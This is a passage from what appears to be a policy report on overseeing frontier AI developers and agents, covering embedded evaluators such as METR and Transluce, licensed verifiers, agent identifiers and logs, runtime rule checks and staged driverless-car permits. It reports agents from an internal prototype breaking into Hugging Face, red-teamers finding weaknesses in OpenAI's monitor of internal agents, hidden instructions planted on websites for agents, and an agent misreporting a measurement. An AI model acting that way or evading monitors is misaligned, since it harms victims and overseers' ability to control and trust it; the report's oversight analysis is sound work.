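Transluce published its conditions in the most detail. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for further access. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which could be almost as informative as the findings.

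The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits, because an internal prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found the same tendency in another prototype, the board's committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Critics also object that the evaluators can learn too little from OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. An employee with doubts about a model might well keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak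 to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like", so OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the topics they will study, and adds that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's role, unlike the other evaluators', looks like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust them.

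### What METR found at Anthropic

The fullest test of embedded evaluation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for oversight because faster research brings new capabilities sooner and leaves less time to examine each model.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, or roughly half a person-year. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.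 METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

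METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's speed has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

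#### What readers can and cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR describes the redacted evidence by type: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

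A reader can therefore see how METR reasoned, how much its answer varies with the method, and roughly what is missing. Outsiders can also compare the figure of 1.4 for all developers with public benchmark results. But they cannot check the estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, or judge how soon the acceleration might stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, understands the assessment to mean that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Governments have only METR's word for this conclusion, which may be the assessment's most important one for them.

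A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to show the committee the full report or any of the redacted material. She acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to check METR's findings as a result, and called this a trade-off the company keeps under review.

Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. But the report could be checked without being published. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's unreleased models. Two of the institute's staff could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. The public still could not check the work itself, but it would no longer depend on a single organisation's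 judgement.

Despite the redactions, the public learned of an estimate that Anthropic had left out of its published report. In August the company wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR could compare the two estimates because it had read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

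### How far METR resembles a bank examiner

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison works well for access, because bank examiners and private AI evaluators both see records that the public never will, but the two differ in most other ways.

| | Examiners in large American banks | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Federal law | Anthropic's agreement |
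| Power to compel | Can demand records and question officers under oath | Can ask, and can report some refusals |
| Power to stop | Regulators can issue orders, impose fines and remove managers | None |
| Money | Compulsory fees from banks | Donations, plus free use of Anthropic's models |
| Number | About 110 at JPMorgan in 2012 | Six |
| Conflicts of interest | Lead examiners rotate, and senior ones wait a year before joining the bank | A colleague without the conflict reviews the work |
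| Publication | Findings mostly secret | Reports public, with redactions |

The last row favours METR, but it also shows why redactions do more damage here than in banking. A bank examiner can keep findings secret because the regulator can act on them. METR can influence Anthropic only by persuading the company or the public, and Anthropic weakens that influence whenever it removes evidence.

The small number of evaluators is less of a problem than it looks. In 2012, JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees and one examiner for roughly every 2,400 of them. If Anthropic had 6,000 employees, six evaluators would be one for every 1,000. But banks report to their regulators in standard forms developed over decades, while METR had to work out its own measures as it went along.

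Even with legal powers and a hundred resident examiners, regulators can miss a problem. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office, and the *New York Times* reported that none of the resident examiners worked in that unit. Embedded evaluators could make the same mistake by studying one training run while the danger develops in another, so there is good reason to let them choose where to look.

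#### Gyges's objections

Gyges (2026) makes the sharpest criticism of the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written in September, before Anthropic had published its terms. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can revoke.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which has real value. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

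METR answers the charge partly by disclosing its conflicts. During the November assessment, one member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR published this and had a colleague check that person's work. METR used most of the free model access to analyse the data for the assessment. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it. These precautions are sensible, but they don't remove the friendships. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and useful. His claim that the RAND money was probably meant for METR all along is weaker, and he admits he cannot prove it.

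The November findings are less of a test of METR's independence than they seem. The headline conclusion supported Amodei's September warning that AI was speeding up AI research, and White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusion. METR's finding about the early warning threshold is better evidence of independence, because it contradicted what Anthropic had told the public.

Gyges is right that METR's staff of about 35 could not oversee the whole industry. Placing six evaluators in each of the five or so frontier companies would take nearly everyone it employs. To grow, METR would have to compete with companies and governments for the same few specialists, though it pays far more than the EU's AI Office.

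METR's own experience best supports the objection that companies can revoke access. It had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, where a bank examiner would have carried on. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic could ease this problem without new law by signing a fixed-term contract that lists subjects it cannot withdraw and requires it to explain publicly if it ends the arrangement early.

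METR has at times described its role more modestly than its supporters do. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not intended to claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its work now goes much further, and it can detect a problem and tell the public. But it still cannot make Anthropic fix anything, so it provides only part of what oversight requires.

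The same limit appeared at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Verifiers with a government licence

A licensing law could give private evaluators the authority that METR lacks. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known proposal for such a law in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, and licensed private firms would enforce that decision. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments have the legitimacy to make the decision but lack the technical skill to enforce it, while private firms can have the skill but not the legitimacy.

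As an example, suppose a government wanted to regulate agents that spend their users' money:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as no more than one unauthorised payment in every million.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to verify that outcome. One might sample payment logs, while another runs its own software beside the agent.
3. Every company that offers such an agent must hire a licensed verifier, but can choose which one.
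4. The verifier sets detailed requirements and checks that the company meets them.
5. The government audits the verifiers. If agents that a verifier approved make too many unauthorised payments, the firm loses its licence.

The verifiers compete, so a firm that finds a cheaper or faster way to check should win customers. The government can update its target without rewriting the technical rules, and its staff can supervise perhaps ten verifiers instead of a thousand companies. That greatly reduces the workload for an authority as short of specialists as the AI Office. The verifiers can also pay market salaries and hire within weeks.

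The scheme depends on the fifth step, in which the government measures results. The government can count unauthorised payments, but not catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose five companies go three years without a catastrophe, giving 15 company-years of data. When an event has not occurred in n trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, which here is 3/15, or 20% a year for each company. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly distinguish an excellent verifier from a useless one.

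For catastrophic risk, the government would have to judge verifiers in other ways. It could give each one a model with a planted flaw, as in the 2025 experiment at Anthropic, and withdraw the licence of any firm that kept missing such flaws. It could also compare a verifier's reports with later incidents and near misses. Both methods require some government experts, so licensing reduces the need for such experts but doesn't remove it.

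#### From SB 813 to the bills in Congress

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to turn this idea into law. As introduced, it would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee that year.

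Hadfield and Clark's proposal would make verification compulsory, while SB 813 offered legal protection as a reward for it. That reward is risky when nobody yet knows which certificates deserve trust, because a lenient certifier could offer its customers both an easy test and protection in court.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's design because its July text would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. The White House's December 31 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors will arrive much sooner than any such law. But it has no licensing system behind it, so there will be no equivalent of the fifth step to show whether those auditors are any good.

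#### What insurers could add

The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. An insurer that covers AI agents similarly loses money if verifiers are lenient, so it has a reason to prefer strict ones. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, follows this model by combining a safety standard for agents with audits and insurance.

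Larger insurers have been more cautious. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. One reason is that many agents could fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an agent's mistake. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the cost will exceed $20 million far less often than once in a hundred years. But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model and share the same fault, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion at once. Nearly all the leading agents run on models from three companies, so a shared failure is a serious possibility.

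Insurance therefore seems best suited to frequent, moderate losses such as Priya's £1,200 boots. It does much less about catastrophes, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit and has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that. It also works only when someone is liable. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable, giving them a reason to buy cover. A liability shield like the one in SB 813 would have weakened that reason.

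### Shopping for a lenient verifier

If companies choose and pay their own verifiers, they may choose the ones who ask the fewest questions. Suppose five licensed verifiers would each detect a certain dangerous model 90% of the time, independently of one another. If the government assigns one at random, the model has a 10% chance of approval. If the developer can quietly try all five and keep the best answer, the chance that at least one approves it is

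1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

The developer could do this without bribing anyone, and every verifier could be honest.

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when companies pay their own evaluators. Bond issuers pay the agencies to rate their bonds, and before 2008 a bank could get preliminary views from several agencies and hire the most generous. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the established agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. This is a problem for regulatory markets, which rely on competition to improve quality. Hadfield and Clark's answer is to have the government license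 and audit the verifiers, which would work only if the government actually withdraws licences.

Financial audit offers a more hopeful case. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, so it risked losing a lot of income if it upset its client. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect audit firms, restricted the consulting they could sell to clients and made lead auditors rotate. In 2023, the board's inspectors still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of inspected audits. The overall rate is lower, because inspectors concentrate on risky audits. But inspectors can find and publish these failures, which nobody could do for METR's redacted evidence.

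The best evidence about who should choose the verifier comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the usual system, in which each factory hired its own pollution auditor, with one in which the researchers assigned auditors at random. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a frontier model. But the arrangement needs no scientific breakthrough, and it helps with the problem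 of who chooses the verifier, which licensing alone does not solve.

If verifiers were assigned, developers could no longer reward the most skilled ones with more business, and a random choice might send a biology specialist to examine a hacking model. A legislature could limit these problems by letting developers choose their main verifier and having the regulator assign a second one to recheck a sample of the main verifier's work. Developers should also have to disclose every verifier they approach, so that they can't hide an unfavourable answer. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers pay their verifiers directly. A short amendment could instead send those fees to the new office in the Commerce Department, which would pay the verifiers and assign the second ones.

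## Identifying agents and recording what they do

Auditors, regulators and victims need to know which agent took an action and who was running it. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it. Researchers have proposed shared technical systems that would make agents traceable, roughly as number plates and registers do for cars.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

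*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the idea. It starts with an agent identifier, a label attached to an agent's messages, requests or payments. A simple identifier shows the recipient only that an AI agent is involved. A more specific one identifies a single running copy of the agent and comes with an "agent card", which can list who built and runs the agent, which tools it can use and what its user has allowed it to do.

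Oversight of agents can also include live monitoring, in which software watches the agent and pauses or blocks it, and activity logs, which investigators can use afterwards to reconstruct events. Live monitoring suits clear violations, such as exceeding a spending cap, because the software has to act immediately. It doesn't require storing the data, so a company can monitor customers whose contracts forbid logging. Logs can reveal slower harms, such as a hiring agent favouring certain applicants for months, but only if someone keeps them long enough, perhaps for longer than the agent runs.

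*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) develops the plan further by separating the identifier from identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and linking them to the agent. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

Existing tools do only part of this job. A login token works at one service, so it cannot link an agent's actions at a shop to its actions at a bank, or link the agent to any sub-agents it created. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

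The 2025 paper also proposes agent channels, which give agents a separate entrance to a website or service. If malicious instructions were spreading from agent to agent, a shop could close that entrance and keep serving people. Agents had a reason to use a separate entrance at the time because they were clumsy with pages designed for humans, but Chan and colleagues warned that this incentive might not last. Browser agents now work on ordinary web pages, so much of it has probably gone.

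### Twelve pairs of boots

Suppose Priya, whose agent overpaid for boots in an earlier section, lets it try again. It finds a genuine bootmaker who makes each pair to order for £120. Priya wants one pair, but the agent orders twelve. After the bootmaker has finished them all, Priya's bank reverses the £1,440 payment.

The two papers leave many details open, but one plausible version of their scheme would produce these records:

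| Stage | Record | Who holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya sets up the agent | Her verified identity, linked to this copy of the agent | A trusted intermediary | A court or other authorised party with a good reason |
| The agent contacts the bootmaker | The identifier and agent card | The bootmaker | The bootmaker, and a regulator that is investigating |
| The agent places the order | Priya's instructions and the agent's steps | The company that runs the agent | Priya, and investigators who show a need |
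| The agent pays | The amount and the identifier | The bank | The bank and its regulator |

Live monitoring software might have prevented the mistake by pausing an order twelve times larger than Priya's limit until she confirmed it. If the order still went through, the bootmaker could use the agent's identifier to find the company that runs it and ask the company to check its log.

The bootmaker already has Priya's name and address from the order, so identity binding adds little here. The useful new information is that an agent placed the order and which company runs the agent. Binding would matter more if someone's agent flooded the bootmaker's website with fake reviews and left no address. The bootmaker could then ask the intermediary to release the operator's name or pass on a claim.

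Finding someone answerable does not settle who pays for the error. That may depend on whether the agent misread "one pair" or Priya typed "12", which the log might show. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that existing identity products and protocols leave this gap in legal attribution open. The company that runs the agent also holds the best evidence of its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to get rid of the log. The bootmaker's and the bank's records would provide a partial check.

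### What exists in late 2026

Companies can already buy products that identify their own agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, manages those agents' identities and access rights. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a newer platform that combines limits on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. These products help a company see what its agents are doing, but they don't help the bootmaker much.

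Some schemes for payments and web browsing are also in use. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in 2025, gives approved agents their own payment tokens so that banks can recognise a purchase by an agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published the same year, has the user sign a digital "mandate" stating what the agent may buy. A bank that received Priya's mandate could see her limit of £120. With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests to websites with a cryptographic key, so that the website can check who runs the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, while the standard was still a draft.

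Government work is at an earlier stage. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what each agent can access and to name the people responsible for it.

In the United States, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had already published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper on agent identity. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

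Nine months later the project was still collecting comments. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists a draft project description as a future step and leaves open whether the centre will build a demonstration. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may cover them. A shop deciding whether to trust a stranger's agent will therefore have to wait or rely on a private scheme.

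That omission matters because many people give an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post by two of the project's staff, warns that this destroys accountability because the shop sees Priya, not her agent. The post says consumer agents are harder to deal with than business ones, because a shop has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. Existing bot detectors don't solve the problem. According to comments to NIST summarised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, companies designed them mainly to block automation, not to confirm that a person had authorised it.

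The US government has the same difficulty with its own AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that its agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Checking rules before an agent acts

Identifiers and logs help mostly after something has gone wrong, while an automatic rule check can stop an action beforehand. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei, which checks an agent's attempts to use its tools against rules about permissions and duties. The language model has no part in deciding whether an action is allowed, so if an attacker tricks it into attempting a forbidden payment, AgenticRei would still block the payment.

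One of their examples is a company's payments agent. Suppose it tries to pay an invoice for £80,000, which the company counts as a high-value payment:

1. The software intercepts the payment and notes who is acting, what the action is and what it affects.
2. It consults the rules. One forbids the agent to make high-value payments alone. Another permits them with approval from the treasury department, and a third gives the permission priority over the ban.
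3. It checks whether the agent has presented an approval from the authority that the rules name.
4. If so, the payment goes ahead and the software registers a duty to report it to the authorities within 15 days, unless the recipient is exempt. If not, the payment stops. It also stops if no rule applies or the software fails.
5. The software logs the decision, with a code that identifies the version of the rules in force.

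Widely used rule engines can allow or deny an action. AgenticRei adds duties that follow from a permission, exemptions from those duties, and explicit priorities between conflicting rules. It also guards against what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep, in which a company gradually relaxes an agent's limits until nobody remembers deciding to trust it that much. In AgenticRei, raising a limit requires changing a rule, which leaves a record.

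Each check took less than 10 milliseconds. At that rate, checking the 100,000 daily actions at the hypothetical company in the first section would take under 17 minutes of computing. People would need 5,000 hours to review the same actions at three minutes each.

But rules stop only what someone has thought to forbid. A ban on selling below cost would have stopped the vending-machine agent from selling its metal cubes at a loss. It is much harder to write a rule that would catch an agent measuring one fly and reporting the result for a whole group. The software also can't make an agent carry out a duty, only track the deadline and alert someone who can follow up.

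Writing the rules requires people who understand both the law and formal logic, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Mistakes are easy to make, and their own example contains one. It requires a Currency Transaction Report, which in American law applies to cash, so a payments agent making electronic transfers would not normally have to file one. The software would enforce the mistaken rule every time. The prototype only simulated the check that an approval was genuine, so the results are better evidence of speed than of security.

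### The stock market's record of orders

The closest precedent for a shared record of automated activity is the Consolidated Audit Trail, an American database of orders for shares and options. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Automated trading was heavily involved, and regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. Many exchanges and brokers held the records they needed, in different formats.

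The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with a plan to follow every order from the customer's broker to its completion or cancellation. It took 14 years to carry out:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The flash crash |
| July 2012 | The SEC adopts the rule |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves the exchanges' plan for the database |
| November 2017 | The exchanges miss the deadline to start reporting |
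| November 2018 | The exchanges start reporting |
| February 2019 | They replace the contractor building the system |
| June 2020 | Brokers start reporting |
| May 2024 | Full reporting of customer information begins |

More than four years passed between the rule and an approved plan, partly because the SEC left the design to competing exchanges, which had to agree with one another.

The database has proved useful. SEC staff used it to find that the number of accounts trading shares in the video-game retailer GameStop each day rose from fewer than 10,000 to almost 900,000 during January 2021. But it does not cover futures, although regulators had traced the flash crash largely to one big sale of futures. Even after 14 years, investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine the database with other records.

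It also costs far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected the central database to cost roughly $50 million a year to run, but the budget for 2025 was close to $250 million. Exchanges and brokers argued for years about who should pay. The SEC approved a formula in 2023, and a federal appeals court threw it out in July 2025.

The original plan was to collect customers' Social Security numbers and dates of birth. After complaints that hackers or officials could misuse a single file on everyone who owns shares, the SEC dropped the Social Security numbers in 2020. In 2025 it also stopped requiring the names and addresses of most individual American customers. Regulators who need a name can ask the broker for it, much as the bootmaker would ask an intermediary. Designing the system that way from the start would have avoided much of the dispute.

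A register of agents would be harder to set up. People who run agents generally lack the licences and common regulator that stockbrokers already had. Agents can also do almost anything that software can, whereas a share order has only a few standard parts.

A law could leave the logs with the companies that already hold them instead of creating a central database. It could set a common format, a minimum storage period and a right for investigators to request records. This could take much less than 14 years, because nearly all the leading agents run on models from three companies. To discourage tampering, each company could send an outside body a short code calculated from each day's log. If the company changed the log later, the code would no longer match.

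### Privacy, downloaded models and unread logs

Leaving the logs with companies makes privacy easier to protect but does not guarantee it. As people use agents for shopping, letters and medical appointments, the agents' logs become records of those people's lives. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because a few companies run many of them. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that access should depend on need. A government department studying the economy might get only totals, a regulator might get records without names, and an investigator might get records with names after an independent adjudicator approved the request.

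Those limits would need legal force, since a government could otherwise widen its own access. The identifiers also create a security risk, because an attacker who learned which websites Priya's agent visits could hide instructions there for it to follow.

Anyone who runs a downloaded model such as Kimi K3 on their own computer can leave out the identifier. The 2024 paper suggests two ways to put pressure on such users. Cloud companies could ask customers running large numbers of agents to prove that they identify and log those agents, and banks or websites could refuse agents without identifiers. Neither method would reliably catch an individual whose agent pretends to be human.

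Refusing unidentified agents could also force people to use a few large companies. Free identifiers would reduce that risk, and a nonprofit could issue them, much as Let's Encrypt already gives websites free security certificates. But an identifier that anyone can get is little evidence that an agent is safe. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified.

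The scheme therefore seems much better at tracing honest companies' mistakes than at catching criminals. Requiring identifiers only for risky actions, such as large payments or orders of dangerous pathogens, would limit the burden on everyone else and give services a reason to check those cases more carefully.

Even a complete log is useful only if it is reviewed, as OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July showed. One person would need about 21 working weeks to read Hugging Face's 17,000 logged actions at three minutes each, so AI would have to do most of the first reading.

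In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, helped to write. It sets out ten practices for companies that train and test agents, including checking that their monitoring works, keeping evidence and coordinating with affected parties. The advice fits the failures in July well, but it is voluntary.

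### Rules for groups of agents

An identifier traces one agent at a time, but in July the agents worked as a group. About 1,200 took part in OpenAI's tests and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the intrusion into Hugging Face. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) cites the episode to argue that making each model safe is not enough, because a group's behaviour also depends on the rules for how its members interact.

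Human institutions often rely on reputation, since people who cheat find it harder to get others to cooperate later. Reputation is less of a deterrent for an agent that its operator can copy or replace. Törnberg therefore proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation responsible, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it used. This depends on something like the identifiers above.

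He draws seven principles from research on human institutions, including Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. Agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it. Those with authority should answer for their decisions and allow appeals. Institutions should separate jobs whose incentives conflict. Agents should judge independently and have reasons to correct errors. People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and should revise the rules when they see how agents respond.

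Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing. Operators would earn credits when their agents review papers and spend them to submit papers. If every paper needed three reviews, an operator would have to supply three reviews for each paper it submitted, so reviewing would grow as fast as submissions. Because the reviewing agents may share blind spots, Törnberg suggests choosing them from different operators and model families, and having them record their judgements before they see anyone else's.

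The evidence for all this is thin. Törnberg reports no experiments and relies on the July incident, theories about people, and MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that he designed and runs. The incident shows that agents can develop their own ways of cooperating, but not that better rules would have restrained them. He proposes testing this by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules.

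Srinivasan and colleagues already did something similar on a small scale in their study of AI programming teams. Naming a safety lead helped, but mutual review did not reliably help, which is a reason to test the credit scheme before relying on it.

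## Holding deployment back until oversight is ready

Authorities can also narrow the oversight gap by delaying deployment. California has done this with driverless cars since 2014 by issuing permits in stages. In AI, Anthropic has begun to slow itself down, and the leading companies are arguing over how to measure a limit they could all accept.

### How California stages driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may put driverless vehicles on the road, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, but the commission's requirements stay the same, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

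| Stage | Who grants the permit | Main requirements for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | A trained driver who can take over, and $5 million of insurance or its equivalent |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a driver, a remote link to the car, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Public use | DMV | 50,000 test miles without a driver, and a safety case |
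| Paid rides | Public Utilities Commission | The matching DMV permit, and a plan for protecting passengers |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for the conditions it will meet. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

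Meeting the mileage requirement proves little by itself. By the rule of thumb used earlier for catastrophes, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the crash rate is probably below 3 per 50,000 miles, or 60 per million. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so a car would need about 1.5 million crash-free miles to show that it is no worse. The permits therefore depend on the safety case, and on officials watching how a company performs at one stage before they allow the next.

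That takes time. Google received its first test permit in September 2014, but Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, could not sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023.

#### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

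Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play all of it to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging.

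Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. Issuing permits in stages gave the DMV this middle option, which is easier to use than a complete ban because it lets a company keep working on the problem. The DMV had taken a milder step that August, when Cruise agreed to its request to halve the fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

Cruise also had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In 2021 NHTSA had ordered about a hundred named companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving within one day. It already had the power to issue the order, so it did not have to wait for Congress. Cruise filed a report but left out the dragging. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the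 deadline for reporting serious crashes to five days.

As in the July break-ins, the company with the most at stake held the best evidence. But the DMV could compare information with another agency, and the crash had happened on a public street with a victim and witnesses. Cruise could delay the discovery by days, though it would have struggled to prevent it.

#### Whether oversight kept pace

Waymo sold roughly 12,000 rides in California in August 2023 and 700,000 in March 2025, an increase of more than fiftyfold in 19 months. In February 2026 it reported over 400,000 rides a week across six US metropolitan areas. The overseers' staff did not grow nearly as fast. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that federal job cuts had removed about three of the roughly seven people on NHTSA's automated driving team.

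Some of the rules also lagged behind deployment. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Under the 2026 rules, police can cite the company. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that local officials can also declare electronic no-entry zones around emergencies, and that a company whose cars violate them may have its permit suspended. The final rules are looser than the DMV's first proposal in at least one respect. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that people who drive the cars remotely need a special permit, but those who only assist them remotely need an ordinary driving licence.

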